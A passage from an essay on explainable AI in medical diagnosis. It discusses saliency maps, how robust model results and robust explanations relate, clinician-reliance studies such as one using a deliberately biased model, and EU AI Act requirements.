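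Durán discusses a case that better supports a weaker version of the premise. Caruana and colleagues found that models predicting the danger of pneumonia to patients classified those with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically correct, because doctors had given patients with asthma more intensive care. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that had made the risk low.

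This pattern would have improved the model's accuracy on held-out data and on data from any other hospital that treated such patients with the same urgency. The model's performance could thus have been robust across many hospitals, and the model would still have been dangerous. Durán counts this as a case in which scrutiny by doctors exposed what technical tests had missed. But the doctors could object only after somebody had found out how the model treated asthma.

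Running the model twice on the same patient's record, once with asthma and once without, would have revealed the problem without a saliency map. A trial might have revealed it too. Grote and colleagues point out that a prediction is not yet a decision, and that a randomised trial would ideally test whether doctors decide better with the model than without it. So a hospital needs to know something about how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, above all where using the model will change how patients are treated, and an explanation is one way to find out.

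The premise about EMR is also too strong, because the plain gradient of a linear formula is an exactly correct explanation but fails EMR across cases. A user who has checked such an explanation against the model can still trust it.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, suggest a different standard. They argue that the outputs of explanation methods can serve science if researchers embed them suitably in their work, and that the outputs should be testable for this purpose. A map that is bright over the lower left lung isn't testable by itself, because it doesn't show what matters about that area. Two more definite claims can be tested. If the network reacted to a cloudy patch there, editing the patch out of the image should lower the score. If the patch comes from an infection, a CT scan or a laboratory test should find the infection. The edited image tests the explanation of the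 model, and the laboratory test provides the kind of evidence that Sullivan asks for.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, think that doctors would make better decisions about individual patients without such maps. A doctor who sees a bright area tends to assume that the network found what she would have looked for there. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients, and think explanations are useful mainly for developing and auditing models. This division fits the evidence well. An auditor can follow up a strange map with an experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters on X-rays, but a doctor with a waiting patient usually can't.

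### One classifier in four situations

Suppose a classifier gives a patient a score of 0.93 for pneumonia, and a map marks her lower left lung. The classifier's results are robust if its accuracy stays within 0.05 of the original figure on all the scanners and patient groups the hospital expects. Its explanations are robust if the explanation methods pass EMR, including when the network changes, and agree with one another.

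| Results | Explanations | What the doctor may infer from the score | What she may infer from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | It is evidence of pneumonia in all the tested conditions | The marked area probably influenced the score |
| Robust | Fragile | It is evidence of pneumonia in all the tested conditions | Nothing about this patient |
| Fragile | Robust | It is evidence only where the classifier has done well | Possibly why the classifier fails elsewhere |
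| Fragile | Fragile | It is evidence only where the classifier has done well | Nothing about this patient |

When both the model and its explanations are robust, the doctor has good reason to use the score and some reason to believe the map. She still can't conclude that the marked area is infected, since the explanation methods may share a flaw or the network may have reacted to something else in that area. She also doesn't know that this particular score is right, since an accuracy of 0.90 means 100 errors among 1,000 patients. Hornischer's theorem also suggests that some fragility is unavoidable near the boundary between two diagnoses.

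The map could help her find those errors, but only if maps for wrong diagnoses tend to look different. Suppose the map is bright outside the lungs in 50 of the 100 wrong cases and in 45 of the 900 correct ones. When a map is bright outside the lungs, the chance of error is then 53 per cent (50 out of 95), and for any other map it falls to about 5.5 per cent (50 out of 905). If the map is instead bright outside the lungs in 30 per cent of both groups, the chance of error is 10 per cent whether or not the map is bright there. Explanations could be equally robust in both scenarios. The hospital can find out which scenario applies only by comparing old maps with the patients' final diagnoses.

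If the results are robust but the explanations are not, one explanation method may mark the lung and another the outline of the heart. Under computational reliabilism, the doctor can use the score and ignore the maps, which is sensible here. She shouldn't write in the patient's file that the network found something in the lower left lung. She also shouldn't distrust the score just because the maps disagree, since explanations can change a great deal while the output hardly changes. If she suspects that the network gives erratic scores for images very similar to this one, a technician can alter the image slightly and see whether the score changes.

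Robust explanations are most useful when the results are fragile. If a doctor knows that DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray networks reacted to the letters at the edge of the image, she can expect them to be less accurate at a hospital that uses different letters. The explanation gives her no reason to rely on their scores there, but developers can use it to try to repair the networks by cropping the letters out and testing again.

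When both the classifier and its explanations are fragile, the doctor has to ask whether her patient resembles those for whom the classifier has worked. If the patient was scanned on the usual machine and has the usual illness, the score still provides some evidence. If the hospital has just bought a new scanner, the doctor should rely on her own examination, and a map that agrees with her shouldn't make her more confident.

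Even a well-justified belief doesn't determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics as soon as the predicted risk rises. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and some of the babies would never have become ill. Both groups put safety first, and both may accept the prediction. However robust the results and explanations were, they would not determine how to weigh the harm of delaying treatment against the harm of treating unnecessarily.

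### Whether explanations improve reliance

People rely on a model well if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. If explanations help them do this, doctors should make fewer mistakes with explanations than with predictions alone, especially when the model is faulty.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions that included chest X-rays. The clinicians also saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. These predictions appeared either alone or with a heat map.

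| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. The maps for the biased model should have warned the clinicians, but showing them recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the researchers knew the model's fault, the result is a fairly direct test of whether doctors will spot a bad model by looking at its explanations. It doesn't show what clinicians could do with training, or with an explanation that stated the fault in words.

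Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a similar problem outside medicine. Their participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from a model that was about as accurate as they were. People with the model's help did better than people or the model alone. Adding explanations didn't increase this advantage, but it made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

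Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a person and a model together outperform either one alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating it as one more indicator of reliability within computational reliabilism. This extension is useful because a hospital relies on the diagnoses of doctors who use the classifier, not on the classifier alone. It also suggests judging an explanation method by whether doctors make better decisions with the maps than without them. If they don't, the maps' stability is of little use in patient care, though it may still matter to an auditor.

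These experiments gave people one explanation at a time. Conflicting explanations would probably help even less, given how arbitrarily the data scientists studied by Krishna and colleagues chose between them. Hiding the conflict would be worse, since a company could then show whichever explanation looks best. A hospital could avoid both problems by having auditors compare the methods before doctors see any map, and showing doctors only explanations found to help.

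### Robustness and explanation in European rules

European rules set separate requirements for robustness and explanation. The 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, whose definition of trustworthy AI Hornischer cites, list technical robustness and safety as one requirement and transparency, which includes explainability, as another. The EU's AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately.

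An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Neither article requires a developer to show that different explanation methods agree, or that a single method gives stable explanations.
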